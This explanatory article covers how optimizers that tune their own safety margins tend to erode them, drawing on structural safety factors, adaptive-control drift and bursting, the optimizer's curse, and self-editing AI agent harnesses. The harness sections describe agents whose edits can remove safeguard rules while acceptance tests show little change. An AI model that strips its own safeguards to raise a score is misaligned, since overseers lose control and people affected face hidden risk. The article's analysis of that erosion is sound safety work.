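# Dangers of letting an optimizer tune the parameters of its own safety envelope

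## What is a safety envelope, and what does it mean to tune one?

A safety envelope is the set of conditions or actions within which engineers consider a system safe, along with the numbers or rules that define its limits. For a delivery drone, it might include a minimum altitude, a maximum distance from home and a battery reserve. The safety margin is the distance between where the system operates and where it would fail. An optimizer is any process that keeps changing a system's settings to raise a score. Usually someone else sets the envelope, and the optimizer looks for the best performance inside it. When the optimizer also tunes the envelope, the same process controls both the system's performance and its safety margin, and the danger is that it uses up the margin. Control engineers have worked on self-adjusting controllers since the 1950s, initially for aircraft. The same arrangement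 has returned with AI agents that rewrite their own instructions.

### Envelopes and margins

For a car following another car, *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) defines the margin as the farthest the car can travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needs to stop under the hardest comfortable braking. While the margin is positive, the car can stop in time. Human drivers use a rougher version. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the official British guidance, recommends a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads, at least twice that in the wet, and up to ten times as much on ice. At 50 mph, those gaps are roughly 45, 90 and 450 metres.

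Aircraft have a safety margin built into their structure. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets a factor of safety of 1.5 for large aeroplanes. Designers take the limit load, the heaviest load they expect the structure to meet in service, and multiply it by 1.5 to get the ultimate load. The eCFR, the current online edition of the code, sets the same factor for large helicopters and requires the structure to carry the limit load without permanent deformation and the ultimate load without failing. Ordinary flights stay below the limit load, so they don't reveal whether the true factor is 1.5 or 1.1. But the extra metal adds weight to every flight, and that penalty is easy to measure.

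Such margins allow for what designers do not know. For small aeroplanes, the eCFR requires special factors of safety for parts whose critical design values are uncertain, including parts that are likely to deteriorate before replacement or that vary with the manufacturing process.

*Safe AI* (2022) describes a safety envelope as an under-approximation of the states that are sufficiently safe. It includes only states that engineers know to be safe. The states outside it include some that they know to be dangerous, but also many that nobody has checked, and some of those are harmless. So an envelope nearly always reduces performance, and part of that reduction doesn't make the system any safer.

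Where the state of a system is a list of numbers, the edge can be an equation. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a paper on keeping small drones apart, uses a function h that is positive inside the envelope, zero at the edge and negative outside, so that the value of h is itself the margin. For two drones,

h = (distance² − D²) + α × (closing term),

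where D is the safe separation. The closing term is positive when the drones are drawing apart and negative when they are approaching each other, and α sets how much that counts. Somebody, or some process, has to choose D and α.

### Feedback, gain and gain margin

The margin is harder to see in a controller. A feedback controller measures what a system is doing, compares it with what the system should be doing, and acts on the difference. Control engineers call that system the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a motor or a room with a heater. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) write the difference, called the error, as e = r − y, where r is the wanted value and y the measured one. The simplest controller applies an action u in proportion to the error, u = k × e, where the gain k sets how strongly the controller reacts.

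Raising the gain reduces the error, up to a point. Åström and Murray give the example of a plant that behaves like three one-second lags in a row. When the target jumps by one unit, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave lasting errors of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, but the output also swings more with each increase in gain.

The swinging happens because corrections arrive late. A correction takes time to work through the plant, and if the error has changed sign by then, the correction pushes the wrong way. At a certain frequency, the correction comes back exactly half a cycle late and reinforces the swing it should have opposed. If the correction is also at least as large as the swing that caused it, the swing sustains itself or grows, and the loop is unstable. The howl of a microphone turned up too high is an example of this feedback instability.

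The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can rise before this happens. A signal at √3 radians per second leaves the three-lag plant half a cycle late and at one eighth of its original size, so a gain of 8 restores it to its original size. A controller with a gain of 2 therefore has a gain margin of 4. Åström and Murray give 2 to 5 as reasonable gain margins.

Now suppose the real plant has an extra half-second delay that the engineers' model leaves out. The delay does not weaken the signal, but it makes the signal lag by a larger fraction of a cycle at higher frequencies. The total lag therefore reaches half a cycle at a lower frequency than before, where the plant lets more of the signal through, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 3.5 instead of 8.

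| Gain | Lasting error | Gain margin on the model | Gain margin with the hidden delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1.6 | 0.7 (unstable) |

Engineers call this unmodelled dynamics, meaning usually fast behaviour of the real plant that the model omits. A gain of 5 is stable in the model but unstable on the plant, while a gain of 1 is comfortably stable on both. *Gain Margin*, a lecture for a University of Illinois control course, describes the gain margin as a "safety factor" for this mismatch. Its rule of thumb is that a loop should stay stable if the plant's gain halves or doubles. The gain margin is closely analogous to the factor of 1.5 on a wing.

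However, a loop with a large gain margin can still be close to instability. Åström and Murray also construct a loop with a gain margin of 266 that oscillates badly, because a small change in gain and timing together would make it unstable. Anyone who includes a margin in a score has to choose which margin to use, and may choose the wrong one.

### Controllers that change their own gains

One reason to let a machine adjust a safety margin is that a fixed margin can be too small or too large. A two-second following gap is too short on ice, and a gap long enough for ice is far longer than a dry road requires. The designers of self-driving cars faced this problem with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for how much room a car must keep around it. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) compares an icy hill with flat, dry pavement and concludes that a single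 worst-case distance is unlikely to produce a vehicle that people will want to use. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the same point about very long following distances, which are safe but hold up traffic and annoy other drivers. In that paper, the parameters in the RSS formulas set the balance between safety and usefulness, and engineers can tune them to the place where the car will drive.

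*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), which surveys ways to keep trial-and-error learning within limits, notes that hard constraints can become too conservative or even impossible to satisfy. It calls designing ways to tighten and relax them adaptively a major practical challenge. *Safe AI* also holds that envelopes must be continually adapted as operating contexts and hazards change.

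High-performance aircraft fly in a wide range of conditions, and Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) explain in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* that constant controller gains could limit such an aircraft to a small part of its possible speeds and altitudes. Engineers therefore wanted a controller that would adjust its own gains in flight. In 1957 Drenick and Shahbender defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it, a definition with no separate term for safety.

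The common design has two parts beyond the ordinary feedback loop. A reference model is a calculation, running alongside the plant, of how the plant ought to respond to a command: how quickly the nose should rise, say, when the pilot pulls the stick. An adaptation law is the rule by which the controller changes its own gains while it runs, so that the real response comes to match the model's. The earliest well-known law, which Whitaker and colleagues published in 1958 and which engineers call the MIT rule, is

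rate of change of θ = −k × e × (change in e per unit change in θ).

Here θ is a parameter of the controller, such as a gain. The error e is now the gap between the plant's output and the reference model's output, and k, previously the controller's gain, is the speed of adaptation. θ moves in whichever direction would shrink the error, and stays where it is when there is no error.

Every term on the right-hand side concerns tracking. Each value of θ implies a gain margin, but the margin does not appear in the rule, so the rule would change θ in the same way whether the margin were 4 or 1.1. Controllers of this family turned out to be capable of slow parameter drift and sudden bursts of oscillation, and Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, considers some practitioners' distrust of them warranted.

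### Three ways to tune a margin

Sometimes the margin is an explicit number, and tuning it means changing that number. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a decision module that overrides an aircraft's controller only as much as a chosen safety distance requires. In a test with seven aircraft starting on a circle 70,000 feet across, the researchers set that distance to 1,500, 1,000 and then 500 feet. All three settings prevented collisions, but the closest approach between aircraft shrank with the setting. A score that counted only collisions would be the same for all three, so it would give an optimizer no reason to keep the extra thousand feet.

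An explicit margin can also come from data. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts the movements of road users, replaces static RSS thresholds with acceleration and braking limits that it infers from recorded trajectories, partly to reduce over-conservatism. These limits may well fit real traffic better than constants would. But the margin is meant for emergencies, and a record of how hard people usually brake is only indirect evidence of how hard they will brake in one.

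A margin can also change without being a setting. The gain in the three-lag example is a performance parameter, which an engineer or an adaptation law raises to reduce the error. Raising it from 5 to 7.9 would cut the lasting error from 0.17 to 0.11, but it would also reduce the gain margin to barely more than 1, without anyone having set the margin directly. A score that counts oscillation gives some indication of how close the loop is to instability, at least under the test conditions, while one that counts only where the output finally settles gives none until the loop fails.

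In AI agents, the margin may lie in text or code that the agent can edit. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". The model is the trained network, and the harness is everything around it that makes it an agent, including the prompts, notes, tools and rules. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts verification rules and permission policies as part of the harness, so some of an agent's safeguards are in the same text as its working instructions. Developers used to write the whole harness by hand, but *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes a newer class of agents that diagnose their recurring failures and patch their own running code.

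Most such systems keep a change only if it passes an acceptance gate, a test that compares the new harness with the old one on a batch of tasks. Zhang and colleagues use two sets of tasks. When the agent proposes an edit, it draws on records of its failures on one set but cannot see the records from the other. Their gate accepts an edit if the pass rate falls on neither set and rises on at least one. The model and the evaluator stay fixed, so the agent cannot change how its edits are judged, but the tests may not cover the safeguards.

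A safety margin is less obvious when it is made of text than when it is made of metal or feet of separation. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) measures one by counting rules. One of the paper's test agents keeps notes that hold login details for several apps, and a note may contain another user's working password. Four overlapping written rules guard against misuse: one names the owner of each note, one has the agent check a login against the requester's own before using it, one has it check the account afterwards, and one forbids using anybody else's login. The paper defines the margin as the smallest number of rules whose removal would push the rate of harm above 5 per cent. With a margin of 2, the agent can lose any one rule without exceeding that rate, and a test of its present behaviour would show almost no sign of the loss.

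### The question

A drone can have a safety envelope that its optimizer cannot change. In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025), the altitude, range and battery limits bind every action, whatever reasons the onboard language model gives for crossing them. Trouble starts when the optimizer can change the envelope. *HGM-Dual* (2026), a method for improving harnesses automatically, defines its whole task as finding the harness H that maximises the expected value of J, where J scores how well the agent does on a task.

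The safety margin m(H) depends on H, which may be a harness, a set of gains, or a separation distance. One process chooses H based on J alone. If J falls whenever m falls, choosing H this way favors preserving the margin. But what happens to m as J rises if J measures m poorly or not at all?

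## Why would an optimizer shrink a margin that protects it?

An optimizer usually shrinks the margin, even when it works as designed. A margin reduces performance, so the optimizer can improve performance by shrinking it. The benefit of the margin seldom appears in the data. When an optimizer picks the best of many tested settings, it also tends to pick one that did well partly by luck. Any one of these effects can shrink a margin on its own.

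### A margin has a price

Suppose a delivery drone has a safety margin m, and each unit of margin adds $1 to the cost of a flight because the drone takes longer routes and flies more slowly. If the chance of a crash on any flight is exp(−m), each extra unit divides that chance by about 2.7. With a margin of 6.9, the drone crashes about once in 1,000 flights.

Suppose the operator sets a limit r on the chance of a crash, and an optimizer looks for the cheapest margin that meets the limit. That margin is m = ln(1/r), which puts the risk exactly at the limit. For r = 0.001, the margin is 6.9. A margin of 9 would also meet the limit, but it would add $2.10 to every flight, so the optimizer never chooses it.

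The general problem is to maximise performance f(x) while keeping the risk R(x) at or below r. Mathematicians combine the two in one expression,

L = f(x) − λ × (R(x) − r),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price on risk. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a set of university lecture notes, derives what the price means. λ is the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the limit loosens. It is zero when the best solution lies short of the limit, because loosening the limit then gains nothing.

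For the drone, λ is 1/r, which is $1,000 when the limit r is 0.001 and $10,000 when r is 0.0001. The stricter the limit, the more an optimizer gains by loosening it by the same small amount. Doubling the limit from 0.001 to 0.002 would save 69 cents a flight. An optimizer that can change only the margin m stops at the limit. If it can also change r, and its score leaves out crashes, it can keep saving money until the margin is zero and the drone crashes on every flight.

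Even an optimizer that respects the limit leaves no room for error in the risk estimate. If crashes are three times as likely as the formula predicts, a drone with a margin of 6.9 crashes on 0.3 per cent of flights, three times the limit, while a drone with a margin of 9 crashes on 0.04 per cent, well within it. The extra $2.10, which looked like waste, was the only protection against an error in the formula.

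Optimization also tends to find the places where the estimate is wrong. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested three engineering problems in which an optimizer relied on a learned model of a safety or production limit. One problem was to design a water network that kept a minimum pressure at every junction. Across the three problems, between 37 and 51 per cent of the optimizer's choices broke the real limit. Adding a fixed margin, large enough to cover the model's error at about 90 per cent of randomly drawn points, lowered the violation rates only slightly, to between 35 and 49 per cent.

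The paper explains this with a simple case in which a decision consists of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1. The real limit is u + v ≤ 1, but the model has learned only v ≤ 1, so its error at any point equals u. A margin of 0.9 tightens the learned limit to v ≤ 0.1 and covers the error at 90 per cent of random points. An optimizer whose score rises with both numbers still chooses u = 1 and v = 0.1, which add up to 1.1 and exceed the real limit. A margin of 0.99 would make the violation smaller but would not prevent it.

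Further tests point to the optimizer's choices as the cause. In almost every run, the margin covered a smaller share of the chosen decisions than of random points equally close to the limit. In the worst run, it covered only 17 per cent of the chosen decisions. When Thind and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the optimizer away from the limit, coverage rose to 100 per cent in 28 of 30 runs. Optimizing against an imperfect model was enough to use up the margin's protection, even though the optimizer had no control over the margin in any of these experiments.

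A limit can also apply to the wrong quantity. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, studied choices such as a maintenance schedule that must fit a budget of crew-hours. All the strategies they compared stayed within budget on average, but several had more than a one-in-five chance of exceeding it. An optimizer constrained only by the average could choose any of these. A rule that limited the chance of an overrun kept to the budget but led to worse outcomes.

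### The benefit is mostly invisible

Now remove the limit and charge the optimizer for crashes instead. If a crash costs $1,000, the expected cost of a flight is

m + 1000 × exp(−m).

The best margin is again 6.9, where the total expected cost is $7.90. At that point, one more unit of margin costs $1 and saves $1 in expected crash costs. The score now includes both costs in the right proportions, so an optimizer given the formula would stay at 6.9.

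But a learner that has only its flight records may have no evidence that margin helps. At a margin of 6.9, each flight has a 0.999 chance of avoiding a crash, so the chance of 100 flights without a crash is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 per cent. After 100 flights, about nine in ten such learners have records in which margin costs money and has no benefit.

| Margin | Crashes per flight | Cost of a flight without a crash | True expected cost | Chance of 100 flights without a crash |
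|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 0.1% | $6.90 | $7.90 | 90% |
| 6 | 0.25% | $6.00 | $8.48 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.67% | $5.00 | $11.74 | 51% |
| 4 | 1.8% | $4.00 | $22.32 | 16% |

A learner that moves down one row after every 100 crash-free flights has a 36 per cent chance of getting from 6.9 to 4 without a crash. If it does, its records will correctly show a saving of $2.90 a flight, but the expected cost of a flight will have nearly tripled, from $7.90 to about $22.

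The one learner in ten that does have a crash in its first 100 flights will usually have only one. It will then estimate the cost of a flight at $16.90, more than twice the true figure, and will probably widen its margin too far. Averaged over all the learners, the estimates are correct, but each drone has only its own history, which most likely favours a thinner margin.

Statisticians have a rule of thumb that the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with n independent trials and no failures is about 3/n. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p) to the power of n, and the rule comes from setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p. The formula that Thind and colleagues use to bound violation rates gives the same figure when there are no violations. After 100 clean flights the bound is 3 per cent, thirty times the true rate at the best margin. Lowering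 it to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 flights without a crash, and a drone that really crashes once in 1,000 flights would manage that only 5 per cent of the time.

Repeating the same kind of flight is therefore a slow way to learn how much protection a margin provides. A learner learns better if its data include a measurement that changes before a failure occurs. In the test with seven aircraft described earlier, a score that included the closest approach would have reflected the thinner margin. Deliberately varying the flights also helps. Control engineers require persistent excitation, meaning input varied enough to reveal every parameter being learned, and routine flying in calm weather doesn't provide it.

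### The best test result is partly luck

Optimizers rarely test only one setting. Suppose one tests ten settings 100 times each, and every setting fails 2 per cent of the time. The chance that a given setting never fails in its 100 tests is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. The chance that at least one of the ten never fails is about 76 per cent. So an optimizer that keeps the best performer will usually report a failure rate of zero for a setting that fails, on average, once in every 50 uses.

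Lucky passes bias the search towards thin margins when thin margins also perform better, but not on their own. Suppose an eleventh setting has a wider margin and fails only 0.1 per cent of the time, but is slightly slower than the other ten. It has a 90 per cent chance of a clean test. Even so, an optimizer that picks the fastest setting with a clean test will choose one of the unsafe ten in 76 per cent of searches. Trying more thin-margin settings raises that figure, because each one is another chance of a lucky pass.

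Decision analysts call the general effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and which option is B doesn't depend on them. A's error must therefore average zero or more.

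The disappointment depends on the number of options and the noise in the estimates. It averages 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three equally good options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce it, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raises their figure for the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54, even though the decision maker picks the right option 73 per cent of the time.

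Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with a prior judgement of how good such options usually are, which pulls extreme estimates towards typical values. Ben-Haim objects that this remedy needs a source for its probabilities. For a safety margin, somebody would have to judge in advance how often settings with thin margins fail, and a process that learns only from its own failure-free records has little basis for doing so.

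The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen language models propose four rewrites at a time, score them on a small set of tasks, and keep the best if it beat the current version. On a fresh set of tasks, their model predicts that the measured gain of the best rewrite will exceed its true gain by an average of

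(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the spread of the measured gains among the rewrites, h² is the share of the variance due to real differences in quality, and κ depends on the number of rewrites compared. For four rewrites κ is 1.03, as in Smith and Winkler's four-option case. If the rewrites are all equally good, h² is zero and the winner's whole advantage is luck.

The acceptance step adds to the error when most changes are harmful. In an example from the paper, a rewrite that worsens performance by one standard deviation of the measurement noise still looks like an improvement about 16 per cent of the time. In those cases, the measured gain averages about half a standard deviation. Harmful rewrites were common in the experiments. After the first generation, only 4 to 39 per cent of proposals improved on the current instructions, depending on the model and the task.

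Hu and Tang checked the loops' scores against 600 tasks not used for selection. The final score exceeded accuracy on those 600 tasks by 13 to 20 percentage points when the selection set had 16 tasks, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In one experiment with 16 selection tasks, a newer model started from instructions that already worked well. The reported gains were 12.5 points at classifying questions and 14.1 at classifying bank customers' queries, but accuracy on the separate tasks fell by 2.2 points for the first and did not change for the second.

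Over whole runs, neither of the stricter acceptance rules, a threshold based on prior results and a second test on the other half of the tasks, beat the simple rule of keeping whichever version scored best. One possible reason is that reusing the same tasks makes the simple rule stricter, because a version that won partly by luck has an inflated score that its successors must beat. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh tasks removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

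These experiments measured accuracy at classification and arithmetic, and the systems edited only their instructions. They show that selection inflates whatever score a loop uses to choose changes. If that score is a safety record, the inflated score overstates the margin. The experiments do not show how large the overestimate would be for an agent with real safeguards. A gate that measures only task success creates a separate problem, because it can accept a change that truly improves performance but removes a safeguard.

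### When the same optimizer widens the margin

The same optimizer, with the same score, will widen the margin if it starts where crashes are frequent. If the drone starts at a margin of 4 and makes 1,000 flights, it will have about 18 crashes. The recorded cost of a flight will be around $22, compared with about $12 at a margin of 5 and less than $9 at 6, so the optimizer will add margin as fast as it can. When harm is frequent, recorded and charged at its true cost, improving the score requires improving safety, and a better optimizer makes the system safer.

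Thind and colleagues obtained a result of this kind. They used a simulator to check the decisions that the optimizer actually chose, then reshaped the margin using the errors at those decisions, rather than fitting it to random points. In 57 of 62 comparisons at equal cost, the new margins led to no more violations than the alternatives. But the simulator could reveal every violation, and violations were common. Their certification test allowed a violation rate of up to 12 per cent, and choosing and checking a single margin took 1,800 simulator runs.

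Multiplying the number of trials behind each decision by the failure rate gives a rough guide to whether a learner will shrink or widen its margin. At the drone's best margin, 100 flights give an expected 0.1 crashes, and most learners will shrink the margin. A fleet that pools 10,000 flights before each change can expect ten crashes. Only about one such fleet in 20,000 would have none, so nearly all of them will have evidence of the crashes the margin is meant to prevent. Pooling works only if the flights are comparable, since 10,000 summer flights may provide little evidence about the risk from ice.

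Observing enough failures does not protect the margin if the score penalizes them too lightly. Suppose a crash costs the drone's operator $10 and other people $990. The operator's cost is lowest at a margin of 2.3, where the drone crashes on one flight in ten. A learner could measure that crash rate perfectly and still choose that margin, even though the average cost of a flight, including the harm to others, is about $102.

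The process that sets the margin must also learn of the failure soon enough, and be able to connect it with the change that caused it. A thinner structural part may save weight on every flight and crack years later, when the optimizer has moved on to other settings. The system must also be able to survive the failures it learns from. A fleet can lose one drone and adjust, but a learner with a single aircraft, or one whose failure would kill people, cannot use crashes to find the right margin. Even when all these conditions hold, selection causes trouble because the candidate that scores best among many still looks better than it is until it is tested on fresh cases.

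### Organisations near the boundary

People under pressure to save money can produce a similar drift. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as a point moving within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unacceptable performance, where accidents happen. Day-to-day choices vary almost at random, but managers push towards lower cost and staff towards less effort, so over time work moves away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

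Overlapping defences make the drift hard to notice. When somebody breaches one, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. So and colleagues found something similar with an agent's overlapping rules. Rasmussen traces the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, berths and schedules made by people in different parts of the business. Each was trying to keep costs down, and none could see how the decisions combined.

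Rasmussen's survey of how industries manage risk also supports the case for optimizers that widen margins. Injuries at work are frequent enough that companies can control them by studying past accidents. Nuclear meltdowns have to be so rare that engineers cannot design from experience, so they rely on predictive models and several independent defences. They can measure how often each defence fails on its own, even though they should never see all of them fail together.

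The evidence for the migration consists of accident investigations and decades of field experience. Rasmussen cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, all of them disasters. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they cannot show how many organisations under the same pressure stayed away from the boundary, or how fast the others approached it. *Going Solid*, which applies the model to patient safety, calls it "descriptive rather than normative". The model has no equation for the speed of the drift and no measured distance to the boundary. Engineers can calculate both for a controller that adjusts its own gains.

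## What goes wrong when a controller keeps adjusting its own gains?

A controller that keeps adjusting its own gains can slowly use up its gain margin while its tracking error shrinks. It can also run smoothly for a long time on badly wrong estimates of the plant, then suddenly start oscillating violently. If it adapts about as fast as the plant responds, the adaptation itself can become unstable. Control engineers worked out most of the causes in the 1980s, during a dispute over whether to trust adaptive control in practice.

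### Drift in the simplest case

Take a plant with a single quantity x that the controller should hold at zero:

x′ = ax + u + d.

Here x′ is the rate of change of x, a is a constant that the engineers don't know, u is the controller's action, and d is a disturbance, such as a steady crosswind. The controller applies u = −kx, which gives

x′ = −(k − a)x + d.

Without a disturbance, x dies away as long as k is greater than a. Since nobody knows a, the adaptation law searches for a large enough gain:

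k′ = γx²,

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. The gain rises whenever there is an error, and it never falls.

If d is zero, a short proof shows that this works. For any fixed gain k* greater than a, the function V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ) changes at the rate −(k* − a)x², which is never positive. V therefore cannot grow, so x and k stay bounded, and x settles to zero.

A disturbance adds the term xd to that rate of change, making it positive whenever x lies between zero and d/(k* − a). The proof therefore fails when the error is small, which is when the controller is performing well. If the disturbance is constant, the gain also never settles. It stops changing only when x = 0, and there the disturbance immediately pushes x away again. Sanei and French prove in *A Comparison Between Two Robust Adaptive Controllers* that, for a slightly more general controller under a constant disturbance,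 x goes to zero exactly when the adapted gain goes to infinity.

The speed of the drift is easy to work out. Once k is well above a, x stays close to the value at which the disturbance and the feedback balance, x = d/(k − a). Putting this into the adaptation law gives

(k − a)² × k′ = γd².

The left-hand side is the rate of change of (k − a)³/3. So, apart from a starting constant that soon stops mattering,

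k − a = (3γd²t)^(1/3).

The gain grows as the cube root of time, without limit, and the error shrinks in the same proportion.

This is harmless in the engineers' model, where the loop is stable for every k above a, but real plants have dynamics that the model leaves out. Suppose that a = 0, γ = 1 and d = 1, and that measurements reach the controller 0.05 seconds late. With this unmodelled delay, the loop becomes unstable at a gain of π/(2 × 0.05), or about 31.4.

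| Time | Gain | Error | Gain margin with the hidden delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 3 | 0.33 | 10.5 |
| 5.6 minutes | 10 | 0.10 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 hours | 30 | 0.033 | 1.05 |
| 2.9 hours | 31.4 | 0.032 | 1.0 (edge of instability) |

An operator watching only the error would see it improve steadily for nearly three hours. If the disturbance is perfectly constant, nothing triggers the oscillation that would reveal how small the stability margin has become.

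A smaller disturbance only postpones the failure. The time to reach a gain k is k³/(3γd²), so if the disturbance is one tenth as large, the gain takes 100 times as long to reach the same value, or about 12 days.

A gain that has drifted causes trouble even if the model is exact. Sanei and French score controllers partly on how abruptly the control action changes. In this example, if the disturbance suddenly reverses, the action starts to change at a rate of 2kd, which is 6 units per second at a gain of 3 and 60 at a gain of 30. That rate has no upper limit because the gain has none.

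### Rohrs's counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that many adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that there were no disturbances and that the engineers knew the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of lags between its input and output. Unmodelled dynamics add lags, so real plants don't meet the second condition.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when both assumptions fail. Their model of the plant was a one-second lag with a gain of 2, but the simulated plant also had two hidden poles. Each pole p contributes a part of the plant's response that changes over time as exp(pt), so that part dies away if the real part of p is negative and grows if it is positive. The hidden poles, at −15 ± 2i, looked harmless because their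 part of the response died away about 15 times as fast as the modelled lag and hardly oscillated.

For a fixed feedback gain k, the poles of the whole loop are the solutions of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0.

By a standard test, a loop described by a cubic with positive coefficients is stable if the second coefficient times the third exceeds the last term. Here 31 × 259 is 8,029, so the loop is stable until the gain k reaches (8,029 − 229)/458, or about 17. The controller started at 0.65, so its gain margin was 26, far above the 2 to 5 that Åström and Murray consider reasonable. At the limit, the loop oscillates at about 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which a correction comes back half a cycle late.

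The controller adapted two gains, one on the command and one on the measured output. The adaptation law changed each gain in proportion to the tracking error times the signal it acted on.

| Command | Disturbance | Seconds plotted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | 20 | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | 20 | no instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 | unstable |
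| 0 | 3.0 | 1,120 | unstable |

In the last two runs, drift used up the gain margin. The disturbance appears both in the measured output and in the error, so the adaptation law multiplies it by itself. The square of a sinusoid has a positive average, which accumulates in the gain. With the disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t, the output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation while the feedback gain drifted until the loop became unstable.

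The scalar derivation applies almost unchanged to the constant disturbance. The lasting error is 3/(1 + 2k), and the gain rises at a rate equal to the square of that error. By this calculation, the gain takes about 800 seconds to climb from 0.65 to 17, while the error falls from 1.3 to less than 0.1. Rohrs and colleagues also report that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance left in the output, as in the scalar case. When they made the hidden dynamics less damped and cut the disturbance to 0.1 sin 8t, the gains drifted more slowly but reached instability at lower values, and the loop failed after about the same time.

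At 16.1 radians per second, the loop failed much sooner and for a different reason. The adaptation law multiplies the error by a signal and accumulates the result in a gain. The controller then multiplies that gain by the same signal. If the error and the signal are sinusoids of the same frequency, the result is a sinusoid that keeps growing even when the error does not. Adaptation therefore creates a second feedback path that gets stronger with time. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant returns the effect half a cycle late, so it adds to the error, and once the combined gain around this path exceeds 1, the oscillation grows on its own.

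In the run with the command at this frequency, the system became unstable while its gains were still well inside the range where a fixed controller would have been stable. A gain margin describes the loop with its gains held fixed and does not cover the path through the adaptation law, so even a margin of 26 gave no protection against instability from that path.

### Bursting

Some adaptive loops become unstable, recover, run smoothly for a long time and then fail again. Anderson explained this behavior, called bursting, in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) and discussed it again in his 2005 review of adaptive control's failures.

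Consider a controller that estimates the plant and calculates its gain from the estimates. The plant is

y′ = −cy + bu,

where b and c are unknown. If the input u is constant, the output settles at (b/c) × u, which reveals the ratio of b to c but neither number on its own. If both are really 1, the estimates 0.5 and 0.5 fit the data perfectly, and so do −0.1 and −0.1. Noise can therefore push the estimates along this line, and nothing in the data pulls them back.

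Suppose the engineers want the loop to have its pole at −p. With estimates b̂ and ĉ, the controller sets its feedback gain to (p − ĉ)/b̂. If the estimates have the right ratio, the real loop has its pole at

−bp/b̂.

For b = c = 1 and p = 2, the results are as follows.

| Both estimates | Feedback gain | Actual pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −4 |
| 0.1 | 19 | −20 |
| −0.1 | −21 | +20 |

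In the first three rows, the output settles at exactly the commanded value, so a record of steady tracking looks the same for all three. As the estimates approach zero from above, the gain rises without limit, and unmodelled dynamics may destabilise the loop before the estimates reach zero. If the estimates jump past zero, the feedback changes sign. With a pole at +20, any deviation doubles every 0.035 seconds and grows a thousandfold in about a third of a second.

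If the plant survives the burst, the burst also ends the conditions that caused it. The input and output now change quickly, so the effects of b, which determines how strongly the output responds to the input, and c, which determines how fast the output decays, can be separated in the data. Because the error is large, the estimates move quickly towards their true values. The loop becomes stable again, the input settles to a constant, and the drift can resume.

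Bursting does not require noise. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives an example in which the plant moves in steps,

next y = θy + a + u,

and the constant a stands for unmodelled dynamics. The controller's model leaves out a. The controller keeps an estimate of θ and uses it to hold y at a target y₀. The only resting point has y exactly on target and the estimate of θ too high by a/y₀, because the model has no other way to account for a. With the estimate frozen there, each deviation of y is multiplied by −a/y₀ at the next step, so the loop is stable only if a is smaller than y₀. With the values Åström uses, adaptation lowers that limit to about 0.95 y₀. If a exceeds it, the adaptation law steers the estimate towards a point where the loop cannot stay. The output starts to swing, the large swings carry much more information about θ than about a, the estimate falls back,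 and the cycle repeats.

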